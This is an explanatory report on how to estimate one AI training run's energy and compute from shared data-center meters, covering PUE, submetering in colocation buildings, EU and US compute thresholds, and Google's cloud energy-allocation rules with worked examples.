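# Separating one training run's energy from shared and multi-tenant data-center loads

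## What does a shared electricity meter say about one training run?

Training a large AI model means running a calculation on thousands of specialised chips, often for months. Each step uses electricity, so the electricity a data center draws puts an upper limit on the computation its machines could have done. Meter readings are therefore useful to regulators, auditors and, perhaps one day, treaty inspectors. Operators already keep these readings for billing, and a monthly total does not reveal any of a company's code, data or model.

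*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes how such readings could support an agreement between states. An operator would declare the work its chips had done. Inspectors would check the declaration, for instance by repeating parts of the work on secured computers, and then compare the computing it required with a total estimated from power meters and similar sensors. A gap between the two would suggest undeclared work. Much of the equipment for this does not yet exist, and the paper lists predicting how much power a given AI job should draw on a given cluster of machines as an open research problem.

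The comparison is easiest where one training run has a building and a meter to itself, but few meters serve only one run. Deciding how much of a metered total belongs to one user, job or run is called attribution. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) remark that attributing energy to the training of a particular model is much harder than it looks, and that people often think it straightforward because training takes place on distinctive hardware in very large facilities.

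### Terms and units

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a kind of scientific notation. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines it as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. Chip makers advertise a rate in FLOP per second, but a run's compute is the rate its chips actually reached multiplied by the time they ran. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten; 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

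A joule is the energy that a one-watt device uses in one second. Electricity bills use the kilowatt-hour, which equals 3.6 million joules, and a gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a million kilowatt-hours. Power, measured in watts, is the rate of energy use. A meter's running total gives the energy used, and readings at short intervals also show how power rose and fell.

Training sets a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. The computer feeds data through the model, scores the result, adjusts the weights and repeats. Inference means using the finished model to answer queries. A training run consists of the jobs that produce one model's weights, although people disagree about which jobs to include.

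IT energy is the electricity that reaches servers, storage and network equipment. The rest of a facility's electricity powers cooling, pumps and fans, or is lost as heat in transformers and power supplies. The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total energy divided by its IT energy. A PUE of 1.2 means that each kilowatt-hour of IT energy comes with 0.2 kilowatt-hours of overhead. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a group that tracks AI hardware, gives an average of 1.14 for specialised AI facilities in the United States in 2023, against 1.43 for all the country's data centers. Some cooling also gets counted as IT energy. The server that Newkirk and colleagues studied has twelve fan modules inside its case, and a meter on its power supply includes their consumption.

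Servers also draw power when idle. The study by Newkirk and colleagues uses measurements from Brookhaven National Laboratory on a server with eight NVIDIA H100 chips, which the manufacturer rates at 10.2 kilowatts. The server drew a steady 1.8 kilowatts when idle and averaged 7.79 kilowatts while training a language model with 13 billion parameters. Its dynamic power during that training, the measured power minus the idle power, was therefore about 6 kilowatts. A stress test of all its processors raised the total draw to 8.4 kilowatts. When the same server trained an image classifier in small batches, it averaged only 4.6 kilowatts because the chips spent much of their time waiting for data.

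### From energy to compute

The relation between a meter reading and a run's compute has three steps. Because PUE is total energy divided by IT energy, dividing the metered energy by PUE gives the IT energy. Multiplying by the fraction of IT energy that went to the run gives the run's own energy. Multiplying again by the number of operations that the machines perform per joule gives the compute:

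C = (E ÷ PUE) × s × η

Here C is the run's compute in FLOP, E the metered energy in joules, s the run's share of IT energy, and η the energy efficiency of compute, in FLOP per joule of IT energy.

The last two terms, the run's share and η, must count the same energy. If the share covers everything the run's servers draw, including idle power, η must be the operations per joule of that whole draw. If the share covers only dynamic energy, it is smaller, and η must be larger to match. Idle power was 23 percent of the total for the Brookhaven server in language-model training, so pairing a share based on dynamic energy with an η based on the whole draw would understate the run's compute by nearly a quarter.

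The share is by far the least certain term on the right-hand side. It can be anything from zero to one, and attribution, the subject of this report, is the problem of finding it. By comparison, raising PUE from 1.14 to 1.43 lowers the answer by about 20 percent. Efficiency is harder to estimate than PUE, but it depends on known hardware and engineering practice, and an expert who knows which chips are in the building can usually estimate it within a factor of two or three.

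The other loads on the meter depend on the building. In a colocation facility, the operator supplies space, power and cooling to several tenants who own their equipment, and the other tenants may draw most of the electricity. A hyperscale region is a group of large data centers that one cloud company runs for many internal and external users, whose jobs start and stop on a shared pool of machines. Even when a single AI developer occupies the whole site, the training run shares it with customers' queries (inference) and researchers' experiments. Storage systems and network switches serve all these jobs at once, and idle machines also draw power. Dividing the metered energy by PUE removes cooling and electrical losses, but all the other loads remain in the IT energy, where only attribution can separate them from the training run.

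### An example facility

A round-number facility makes the effect of attribution easier to follow.

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Average power at the meter | 100 MW | assumed |
| Period | 90 days, or 2,160 hours | assumed |
| Metered energy | 216 GWh | 100 MW × 2,160 hours |
| PUE | 1.2 | assumed |
| IT energy | 180 GWh, or 6.48×10^14 joules | 216 GWh ÷ 1.2 |
| Energy efficiency of compute | 3×10^11 FLOP per joule | assumed |
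| Compute for the whole meter | 1.9×10^26 FLOP | IT energy × efficiency |

The IT equipment in this facility draws 83 megawatts on average. That could power about 10,700 servers, containing about 86,000 H100s, if each drew as much as the Brookhaven server did while training a language model.

The efficiency figure comes from the same kind of server. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Training runs reach only part of this peak, because chips wait for data and for each other. Eight chips at 40 percent of peak perform about 3.2×10^15 operations per second, and dividing by the server's rated 10.2 kilowatts gives 3.1×10^11 FLOP per joule. Later calculations for this facility keep the figure fixed at 3×10^11, so any change in the answer comes from the share.

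Because 40 percent is a middling figure, 1.9×10^26 FLOP is an estimate of what the whole meter could represent, not a strict upper limit on the run. Rated power overstates what servers draw. If each server draws the measured 7.79 kilowatts instead of the rated 10.2, the same chips at 40 percent deliver 4.1×10^11 FLOP per joule, and the whole meter corresponds to 2.7×10^26 FLOP. A skilled developer may also get more than 40 percent out of the chips. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a worked example from the European Commission's guidelines for AI developers, in which 370,000 hours of H100 time amount to 6.5×10^23 FLOP. That is 4.9×10^14 operations per second for each chip, roughly half of peak. At the measured server power, it implies 5×10^11 FLOP per joule and 3.2×10^26 FLOP for the whole meter.

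So an upper limit requires the highest plausible efficiency and the lowest plausible PUE. Even 5×10^11 may be too low for some sites. Chips typically perform about twice as many operations per second each time the number format halves in length, so the efficiency of a run in 8-bit arithmetic could be well above that figure. Newer chips also do more per joule than the H100, and Epoch AI assumes an improvement of 26 percent a year when estimating future hardware. An inspector who does not know what equipment is in the building has to allow for the most efficient that could be there.

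The lower limit is zero, whatever efficiency is assumed. The meter would show the same 216 GWh if every machine had spent the 90 days answering customers' queries, or if the building had held no AI developer. High consumption doesn't prove that the machines did much computation, since about 46,000 of the Brookhaven servers would draw 83 megawatts even when idle. To raise the lower limit above zero, an inspector needs evidence that a run took place and used at least a certain amount of energy, such as a record of the job or a separate meter on the machines that ran it.

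Proof that other loads consumed part of the IT energy therefore lowers only the upper limit on the run's energy use, while proof that the run itself consumed a certain amount raises only the lower limit. Some records do both, and an inspector can combine them to narrow the range for a facility like this one.

### The legal thresholds

The share has legal consequences because several laws now attach duties to a model once its training compute passes a fixed threshold. In the EU the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, counted cumulatively across all of the model's training. A general-purpose model above it is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", the condition for classing it as a model with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text of the AI Act consolidated to 27 July 2026. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025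 and enforcement began in August 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026. The Commission can amend the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged it to do so because tens of models were about to pass the threshold, and that it had made no commitment.

The American state laws use a threshold ten times higher. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published in October, lists three states with such laws: California, New York and Illinois. California's law, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which train a model further after its first run, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).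 New York's law uses the same threshold and also counts this later training, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois adopted the 10^26 threshold in July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Its act takes effect on the same day as New York's, but many of the duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

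Both thresholds fall within the range consistent with the example meter reading. At the assumed efficiency, a run reaches 10^25 FLOP with 9.3 GWh of IT energy, about 5 percent of the facility's total, and 10^26 FLOP with 93 GWh, or 51 percent. A run that used a tenth of the IT energy would therefore exceed the European threshold but fall far below the American one, and a run that used two thirds would exceed both, yet the meter reading would be the same in either case. If the machines achieved 5×10^11 FLOP per joule, the shares needed to reach the thresholds would drop to about 3 and 31 percent.

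Small sites don't require attribution. A facility that averaged less than about 5 megawatts over the same 90 days could not have produced 10^25 FLOP at the assumed efficiency, whatever its machines were doing. At 5×10^11 FLOP per joule, the cut-off is about 3 megawatts. These cut-offs hold only if the efficiency figure really is a maximum, and they apply only to that site and period. The laws count a model's total training compute, and a developer may have done other parts of the training in another building or in an earlier quarter.

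Developers have far better information than an outsider with a meter. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the Commission's guidelines allow developers to estimate training compute from their records of chip use or from the model's design, within an error margin of 30 percent. An outsider with only the example meter could only place the run's compute between zero and 1.9×10^26 FLOP, even if they knew the efficiency and the PUE perfectly. To get close to the developer's margin, they would need evidence about both the run and the other loads in the building.

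## How far does metering each tenant separate the loads in a colocation building?

A colocation operator sells power to each tenant, so it often meters their circuits separately for billing. Those readings make it possible to exclude the other tenants' electricity from an estimate of one tenant's compute, but they do not show what that tenant's machines were doing.

### From the utility meter to the rack

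Electricity passes through the utility's meter to the switchgear, the large switches that route power into the building. Backup generators also connect here, and a transfer switch selects between them and the grid. One branch then feeds chillers, pumps and lighting. Another feeds uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs), battery systems that keep the machines running until the generators start. The UPSs feed power distribution units (PDUs), which split the supply into circuits. Each circuit ends at one or more racks, the metal frames that hold the servers.

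For EU reporting, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to measure total energy on every supply line ahead of the transfer switchgear, and to measure generator energy separately. They must measure IT energy at each UPS that feeds IT equipment, or at the PDUs if the building has no UPS.

Neither measuring point necessarily separates the tenants, since one UPS can serve several of them. A tenant's share can usually first be measured on the circuits that leave a PDU. A company that leases a whole hall may have dedicated UPSs, so its share can be measured there. A company with a few racks in a shared room depends on meters on single circuits or in the racks' power strips. Racks often have two feeds so the machines keep running if one fails. An inspector has to add the readings from both, because a reading from one could miss half the energy.

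A meter at the UPS counts as IT energy the losses in the PDUs and cables below it, which a meter at the rack would exclude. The UPS reading is therefore slightly too high, but it is still valid as an upper limit.

### Contracts, submeters and invoices

An operator keeps records of different quantities for the same tenant. The contract sets a capacity, the most power the tenant may draw at any moment. The submeter records the energy the tenant used. The invoice may start from that reading and add a share of the energy for cooling and electrical losses.

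Contracted capacity overstates energy because servers rarely draw their full rated power. Newkirk and colleagues combined the Brookhaven measurements with published benchmark results from a commercial cluster of similar H100 servers. Even the heaviest training jobs drew an average of no more than 76 percent of the 10.2-kilowatt rating. Estimates based on rated power differed from the measured values by 27 to 37 percent, compared with about 11 percent for a model based on the number of operations.

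Suppose that a tenant contracts for 6 megawatts and installs as many H100 servers as their ratings allow, which is 588. If they all behaved like the Brookhaven server, the tenant would draw the following amounts:

| Work on the 588 servers | Average power | Share of contracted capacity |
|---|---|---|
| None (idle) | 1.1 MW | 18% |
| Training an image classifier in small batches | 2.7 MW | 45% |
| Training a 13-billion-parameter language model | 4.6 MW | 76% |
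| Stress test of all processors | 4.9 MW | 82% |

Multiplying the contracted 6 megawatts by the hours in the period would overstate the language-model run's energy by about 31 percent, even if the run occupied every server throughout. An efficiency figure derived from rated power can hide this mistake, because it understates the operations per joule by about as much as the contract overstates the joules. The number of servers also can't be determined from the contract, because a tenant who has measured its servers' real draw may install more of them, up to about 710 if each one peaks at 8.4 kilowatts.

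The gap may be wider for whole sites. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) estimated the electricity use of 403 large American sites, a category that includes colocation buildings serving big cloud companies. The sites' capacity averaged 39.9 megawatts, including cooling, so together they would have used about 141 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a thousand GWh) if they had run at capacity for a year. They assumed average loads between 48 and 70 percent of capacity, with 58 percent as the central case, which gave 68 to 99 terawatt-hours. The assumed loads are for cloud sites of many kinds, and a building full of training jobs could well run closer to its capacity.

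Where no submeter exists, contracted capacity still gives an upper limit on the tenant's power, provided that circuit breakers or other equipment stop the tenant from exceeding it.

### Dividing the common load

Take a smaller building than the 100-megawatt facility, with three tenants whose submeters average 6, 3 and 1 megawatts. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses take another 2 megawatts, so the whole building averages 12 megawatts and its PUE is 1.2. The tenants share the cooling plant, and no meter separates their parts of its consumption. To bill for it, the operator needs an allocation rule, an accounting convention for dividing shared energy. A simple rule divides the common load in proportion to each tenant's metered energy:

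| Tenant | Submeter | Share of common load | Total on the invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 MW | 1.2 MW | 7.2 MW |
| B | 3 MW | 0.6 MW | 3.6 MW |
| C | 1 MW | 0.2 MW | 1.2 MW |
| Building | 10 MW | 2 MW | 12 MW |

An inspector who has A's submeter reading can ignore the two right-hand columns. Over 90 days, 6 megawatts is 12.96 GWh, or 4.7×10^13 joules. At 3×10^11 FLOP per joule, that is 1.4×10^25 FLOP. The submeter measures IT energy directly, so the calculation needs neither the PUE nor the split. In the formula for a run's compute, the reading replaces E ÷ PUE, and s becomes the run's share of the tenant's energy instead of the building's.

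An inspector who has only the invoice must undo the operator's split of the common load to find a tenant's IT load. Dividing A's 7.2 megawatts by the PUE gives the correct 6 megawatts, but only because the operator used the proportional rule. If the operator had instead divided the common load by contracted capacity, and the tenants had contracted for 8, 8 and 4 megawatts, A's invoice would show 6.8 megawatts. Dividing that by 1.2 would give 5.7, about 6 percent too low, and the same calculation for C would give a result 17 percent too high. Because an upper limit cannot be lower than the tenant's real consumption, an inspector who does not know the rule should treat the whole 6.8 megawatts as IT load, which may overstate A's consumption but cannot understate it.

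An operator can check the submeters against the building's total. In this example, the tenants' readings and the common load should add up to 12 megawatts, apart from small metering errors. If they add up to 11, a megawatt is going to circuits that no submeter covers, and those circuits might feed A's machines. The check works only if the common load has its own meter, because an operator who calculates that load by subtracting the tenants' use from the total will always get a match. The generators also need meters, since their output does not pass through the utility's meter.

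### When the tenant is a cloud company

Even a perfectly accurate submeter measures only the total power drawn by a tenant's circuits, and the tenant may run many unrelated jobs on them. Suppose tenant A is a cloud company that leases a hall, installs its own servers and rents the chips to several AI developers. The operator's submeter would still show an average of 6 megawatts, but any one developer might account for nearly all of that or almost none.

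The EU regulation distinguishes colocation from co-hosting, where the operator also supplies the equipment and customers run their own applications on it. A cloud company that leases a hall is a colocation customer, but it sells its own customers something close to co-hosting.

CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, did business this way in 2025. It ran chips in buildings that it leased from Core Scientific, a bitcoin-mining company that had converted some of its sites, and its customers included Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft also sells computing to other companies, so a chain of this kind can put three companies between the utility and the developer who starts a training job. Each would normally have access to different information:

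| Company | Information it normally has | Information it normally lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Building operator | Readings from the utility meter, UPSs and tenants' circuits | Which customer or job used each server |
| Cloud company | Power readings from racks and servers, and records of who rented them | What its customers' jobs were for |
| AI developer | Its own job records and a bill for chip time | Readings from the building's meters |

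The colocation business model limits what operators can measure. EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide to the EU's reporting rules from the trade body for European data centers, explains that colocation operators neither own their clients' IT equipment nor have access to it. Developers can't learn much about energy use from their bills either, because large cloud companies typically charge training customers by the number of chips and hours of use, as Newkirk and colleagues note.

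Rental records can still lower the upper limit for one customer. If a developer rented 400 of A's servers for the full 90 days, those servers could not have averaged more than their combined rating of 4.1 megawatts, so the limit on the developer's IT power would fall from 6 to 4.1 megawatts. Rated power is a poor estimate of consumption, but it works well as the ceiling the inspector needs here.

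This calculation relies on the cloud company's records, and the operator can use its submeter to check only the total. The same developer might have rented more servers through a subsidiary, or from tenant C. When several customers share a server at the same time, a list of rented machines is also not enough to separate their energy use.

### What operators and tenants must disclose

In the EU, the operator of any data center with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT equipment must report the site's total energy and IT energy for the previous calendar year to a European database each year. The European Commission and the country concerned can see each site's figures but must keep them confidential, and the public sees only totals for each country and the whole EU. A cloud company in a leased hall does not report its own share, because the building's operator is responsible for reporting.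 The operator may collect data from its colocation customers, anonymously if necessary, so its own records may not show which customer each figure belongs to.

A national authority could use a site's annual report to set an upper limit on all the computing in the building, but the limit would be loose. If the three tenants together drew the same 10 megawatts all year, the report would show 87.6 GWh of IT energy. That corresponds to 9.5×10^25 FLOP, about four times what the building could have performed in the 90 days of interest. The regulation also requires operators to keep records of their measuring points and devices for at least ten years, which would help an inspector look beyond the annual report.

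The European Commission proposed a public rating scheme for individual data centers in September 2026. The European Parliament and the Council then had two months to examine it before it could enter into force, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026), and the first labels are due in 2027. Under a draft from March, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), a label includes the site's name, operator, location, size category and PUE class, but nothing about its tenants. Class B covers PUEs above 1.15 and up to 1.25, so an outsider could get a fairly good PUE from a label. They could not get the site's total energy use, which they would need to divide by the PUE, because the top size category covers everything above 10 megawatts.

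A revised draft from July matters more for attribution because it requires operators to measure IT energy at the racks, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026). Most racks belong to a single tenant, so an operator who followed this rule could calculate each tenant's energy from the readings, even though it would report only the sum. The change would also raise PUE values slightly, because metering closer to the servers excludes cable losses from IT energy, the denominator of PUE. Linklaters, a law firm, instead expects PUE values to improve. The draft also exempts data centers that support defence and civil protection, so some government sites would not report.

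Companies also report emissions from electricity, mostly under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, an international accounting standard. Scope 2 covers emissions from the electricity a company buys, and Scope 3 covers emissions elsewhere in its supply chain. A tenant's electricity can fall under either. According to Deloitte's *7.3 Lessee Accounting for Emissions From Leased Assets*, a tenant that reports by operational control, and has operational control of the leased asset, counts the electricity under Scope 2. A tenant that reports by financial control, but lacks financial control of the asset, counts the same electricity under Scope 3 as an upstream leased asset.

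*Future of Internet Power GHG Emissions Report*, from the sustainability consultancy BSR, found that the Protocol's rules for colocation could be read in different ways, and that an operator and its client could both report the same electricity under Scope 2. An inspector who added the building operator's report to tenant A's could therefore count A's 6 megawatts twice.

Emissions figures are also a poor guide to energy use, since a company can buy renewable power certificates that reduce its reported Scope 2 emissions to zero without changing how much energy its machines use. For example, Meta reported 273 metric tons of carbon dioxide from its data centers in 2022 after counting such purchases, while an outside analysis based on the actual mix of power on the grid put the figure above 3.8 million tons (Jhaveri and Palat, 2025, *Measuring and Standardizing AI’s Energy and Environmental Footprint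 to Accurately Access Impacts*). To calculate energy use from an emissions report, an inspector would need the emissions figure based on the local grid and the emissions per kilowatt-hour that the company assumed.

Equinix, a large colocation company, shows each customer its allocated emissions and the site's PUE through a customer portal, according to its *Sustainability Tool Methodology*. Practice varies between operators, however, as Schneider Electric's *A Colocation Provider’s Guide to Allocating Emissions to Their Tenants* points out. Cloud companies have even less guidance on dividing their emissions among their own customers. *An Allocation Model for Attributing Emissions in Multi-tenant Cloud Data Centers* (2023) reports that the Protocol's guidance for the computing industry offers no method for companies that serve many customers with shared software in shared data centers.

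A draft revision of the Protocol's rules on purchased electricity, released for comment in late 2025, would have companies match their electricity use with clean supply hour by hour. The Uptime Institute (2025), which advises data-center operators, called the proposed accounting overly burdensome. Hourly records would be much more useful to an inspector than annual totals because they would show electricity use during the weeks of a run, but they would still cover everything on the tenant's circuits.

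Neither the EU's data-center rules nor the Protocol requires anyone to publish the energy used by a single job. The EU's AI Act comes closer by requiring developers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. A developer who does not know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources used, but that estimate cannot serve as an independent check on the compute.

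The United States has no standard reporting of AI energy use. Jhaveri and Palat propose a mandatory federal scheme, with suggested thresholds that would cover data centers with more than 10 megawatts of IT load and developers who train models above a set compute budget. The developers' reports could link energy use to particular models, which building reports alone cannot do.

### The effect on one run's limits

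At the assumed efficiency and a PUE of 1.2, the total energy used in the three-tenant building over the 90 days could have powered a run of up to 2.3×10^25 FLOP, more than twice the EU's threshold of 10^25. Submeters reduce the upper limit to 1.4×10^25 for a run on A's circuits, 7.0×10^24 for one on B's and 2.3×10^24 for one on C's. An inspector could then conclude that neither B nor C had reached the threshold in this building during this period, but that A might have.

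The conclusion about B depends on the efficiency figure. At 5×10^11 FLOP per joule, B's energy would allow 1.2×10^25 FLOP, and only C would remain below the threshold. The limits also assume that the run stayed on one tenant's circuits. If a developer leased A's hall and rented all of C's machines, the inspector would have to add the two readings, which would give an upper limit of 1.6×10^25 FLOP at the original efficiency.

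The lower limit remains zero for every tenant, because idle machines or inference could account for a submeter's reading, as they could for the whole building's. The building operator has the submeter but not the job records needed to rule this out. If those records showed that A's hall had done nothing but one training run, the same 12.96 GWh would measure that run's energy, and the lower limit would rise almost to the upper one.

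## How does a hyperscale operator divide the power of shared machines?

A cloud company that runs its own data centers has the building's meter readings and records of the jobs on each machine. But it still needs a rule for allocating power, because two jobs on one machine share its idle power and hundreds of teams may use the same storage system.

In *Carbon accounting in the Cloud* (Schneider and Mattia, 2024), Google describes in detail how it divides its data centers' electricity among internal users, mainly so that teams and customers can see their carbon emissions. Each user is a group, such as the one behind YouTube or the one that runs Compute Engine, Google's machine-rental service. A user may run thousands of jobs, so its share of the electricity can cover far more than one training run.

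### Idle and dynamic power

Google samples each machine's power every five minutes and averages the samples by the hour. Over 90 days that gives nearly 26,000 samples per machine, plenty for an energy total, though too few to show the rapid rises and falls within a training job. Google also keeps a record of each machine's idle power and uses it to split the hourly figure into idle and dynamic power:

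idle power = the lower of recorded idle power and measured power

The rest is dynamic power. Taking the lower value prevents a faulty idle record from making it negative.

Separating idle power from dynamic power matters because a server's power does not rise in proportion to its work. Schneider and Mattia cite a 2007 estimate that idle power makes up about 60 percent of an average server's energy use. If one task uses 40 percent of a machine and an identical task joins it, the power rises by only about 30 percent. Idle and dynamic power also have different causes. Google installs machines because users want capacity to be available, so it assigns idle power to whoever reserved the capacity, and it assigns dynamic power to whoever did the work.

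Some machines are dedicated, meaning that a single group controls them, and that group is charged for all their idle power. For shared machines, Google adds up the idle power of a whole cluster, usually a group of machines in one building, and divides it by the resources each user has reserved. To add processors, memory and disks together, it weights each resource by the power it draws when busy. One processor core counts about the same as 20 gigabytes of memory, 1 terabyte of solid-state storage or 6 terabytes of hard disk. In units of one core, the rule is:

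W = cores + memory ÷ 20 + solid-state storage + hard disk ÷ 6

user's idle power = idle power of its dedicated machines + (user's W ÷ all users' W) × idle power of the cluster's shared machines

Suppose one user reserves 600 cores and 8,000 gigabytes of memory, and another reserves 200 cores, 6,000 gigabytes of memory and 3,000 terabytes of hard disk. Both have a W of 1,000, so the operator assigns them equal amounts of idle power, although the first has three times as many cores. Leaving a reservation unused does not reduce either user's share.

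Google divides dynamic power separately for each machine and hour:

user's dynamic power = the sum, over all machines, of dynamic power × (user's processor use ÷ all users' processor use)

The unit of processor use corrects for speed differences between processor types. Schneider and Mattia acknowledge that the formula probably assigns too little power to users whose jobs need a lot of memory. The formula would work even less well for a shared AI machine, because it counts the work of the host computer's ordinary processors, while the AI chips draw most of the power.

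### Storage and other shared services

A training job reads its data from storage and regularly saves copies of the model's weights there. At Google, the storage machines belong to a storage team, and the method assigns their energy use to the teams that use them.

For the largest services, including the file system Colossus and the databases Spanner and Bigtable, Google has records of what each user consumed. Idle power needs no further step, because Google's reservation records already list this capacity under the team that uses the service. Dynamic power moves from the service to its users by this fraction:

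fraction moved to a user = user's processor use through the service ÷ the service team's total processor use

For Colossus, Google replaces processor use with a weighted sum of processor, solid-state and hard-disk use.

These records cover about two thirds of shared-service energy. For the remaining third, Google has no detailed records and relies on the prices that its teams charge each other:

fraction moved to a user = user's payments for the service ÷ the provider's total costs

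If the provider's revenue from the service exceeds its total costs, the revenue becomes the denominator, so no more than 100 percent of the energy can be reassigned. In the paper's example, the advertising team pays $1,000 of the $10,000 that a storage service called Blobstore earns in a day, so it is assigned 10 percent of Blobstore's energy. Google runs this step twice because some services use others. In tests, further rounds made little difference.

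Both kinds of transfer can distort an inspector's estimate of compute. Storage uses energy but performs almost none of the run's operations, so adding its energy to the run and multiplying by an AI server's efficiency would overstate the compute. It is better to subtract storage from the building's total as a separate load. But the cost-based figures are unsafe to subtract because they ignore location. The advertising team is assigned 10 percent of Blobstore's energy at every site, including any where it stored nothing. Subtracting such a figure from one building's meter reading could push the upper limit on the run's energy below what the run used.

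Google also uses prices when it divides a product's energy among outside customers, in proportion to the quantity each customer bought and the list price. If two versions of a product use the same amount of electricity in the same region but one costs 20 percent less, the customer who buys the cheaper version sees a footprint 20 percent lower.

### The method since 2024

Google Cloud's current documentation, *Carbon Footprint reporting methodology*, still follows the paper's main steps. Google divides dynamic power by processor use and idle power by reserved resources, then allocates the energy of shared services by use or, where records are insufficient, by internal cost. The documentation is less detailed than the paper, since it describes hourly power without giving a sampling interval and has no separate idle-power rule for dedicated machines.

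Changes in how Google allocates emissions have altered customers' reported figures even where the machines stayed the same. According to Google Cloud's *release notes*, reported emissions for Kubernetes Engine, a service that manages customers' software across many machines, fell from February 2024 because Google had changed its internal cost allocation. In February 2026, Google began to assign emissions from AI inference that it had previously assigned to no cloud service, which raised customers' figures, mainly for its AI platform, Vertex AI. Google postponed the next scheduled revision from August to September 2026 to account for clean-energy certificates, according to the release feed for Google Cloud's *Carbon Footprint*. Certificates affect reported emissions but not the division of energy.

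### One cluster under three rules

Schneider and Mattia illustrate the method with a 16-megawatt cluster shared by two users. One runs priority jobs and holds all the reservations. The other uses spare capacity and must give it up when the first needs it. The machines draw 6 megawatts when idle. By day they run at 80 percent of capacity and draw 14 megawatts, with the priority user doing three quarters of the work. At night they run at 60 percent and draw 12 megawatts, and the two users split the work equally.

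Suppose that the second user is a training run, and that day and night last 12 hours each. Google's rule assigns all the idle power to the priority user. That leaves 8 megawatts of dynamic power to divide by day and 6 at night. The run is assigned a quarter of the daytime dynamic power, or 2 megawatts, and half of the nighttime dynamic power, or 3 megawatts.

Other rules are equally defensible. An operator could divide all the power by use, which would give the run a quarter of 14 megawatts and half of 12. Or it could assign each user its own dynamic power and split the idle power equally. The last column of the table converts each result to compute over 90 days, using the same 3×10^11 FLOP per joule as the other examples. The paper's figures measure power at the machines, so the conversion needs no PUE adjustment.

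| Rule | Day | Night | Energy per day | Compute over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's rule | 2 MW | 3 MW | 60 MWh | 5.8×10^24 FLOP |
| All power by use | 3.5 MW | 6 MW | 114 MWh | 1.1×10^25 FLOP |
| Own dynamic power plus half the idle power | 5 MW | 6 MW | 132 MWh | 1.3×10^25 FLOP |

The cluster uses 312 megawatt-hours a day in every case, and the run performs the same operations. But the highest estimate of the energy attributed to the run is 2.2 times the lowest, and the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP falls between the amounts of compute that those two estimates imply.

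Part of the spread comes from applying a whole-server efficiency to Google's figure, which contains only dynamic energy. The example is simple enough to estimate the run's operations without this mismatch. Power rises by 1 megawatt for each additional 10 percent of capacity in use, so the cluster would draw 16 megawatts if fully used. The run occupied 20 percent of capacity by day and 30 percent at night, which is equivalent to using the whole cluster for 6 hours a day and would take 96 megawatt-hours daily. If operations are proportional to use, and the efficiency figure describes fully loaded machines, the run performed 9.3×10^24 FLOP in 90 days, which doesn't match the result of any of the three rules.

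### The Shapley value

The third rule in the table gives what game theorists call the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953. To find it, imagine the users joining one at a time and charge each for the power it adds. Then average each user's charge over every possible order:

user's charge = the average, over all orders, of (power with the user and those before it − power with only those before it)

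Two users can join in two orders. By day, if the run joins first, the cluster has to be switched on for it and draws 8 megawatts, of which 6 are idle power and 2 are dynamic. If the run joins second, it adds only the 2 megawatts of dynamic power, so its average over the two orders is 5 megawatts. At night, the run adds 9 megawatts if it joins first and 3 if it joins second, for an average of 6.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions: the charges add up to the total, users who always have the same effect get the same charge, a user who never adds anything gets no charge, and a user's charge for two loads combined is the sum of its charges for each. The result still depends on what would have happened without the users. The calculation above assumes that the operator would switch the machines off if nobody needed them. If they would stay on anyway, the run adds only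 2 or 3 megawatts in either order. Its Shapley value is then the same as its charge under Google's rule, and neither user causes the 6 megawatts of idle power.

The calculation becomes impractical as users are added, because it requires the energy use of every combination of users. Eight users form 255 combinations, and 32 users form 4.3 billion. Accounting systems therefore approximate it. *FaasMeter* (2024), which divides energy among short programs that share a server, splits the idle power evenly among them, as in the third rule.

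Two studies from 2026 tested how far simpler rules depart from the Shapley value. Both looked at inference, where a chip processes many users' requests together in a batch and its power sensor measures only the total. In *Request-Level Energy Attribution for Batched LLM Serving*, which presents a system called JouleShare, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the energy of all 255 combinations of requests in each group of eight, for a total of 40,800 measurements. The simplest rule, which divides a batch's energy by tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), assigned nearly a quarter of the energy to the wrong requests. Dividing in proportion to what each request uses when run alone misassigned 8 to 10 percent, but an operator can't run every request separately.

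The token rule's largest error was for a request with an 8,254-token prompt, to which it assigned 2,528 joules, compared with a Shapley value of 975 joules. A chip processes a long prompt quickly, many tokens at a time, but generates an answer one token at a time, so counting both kinds of token equally assigns too much energy to requests with long prompts and short answers.

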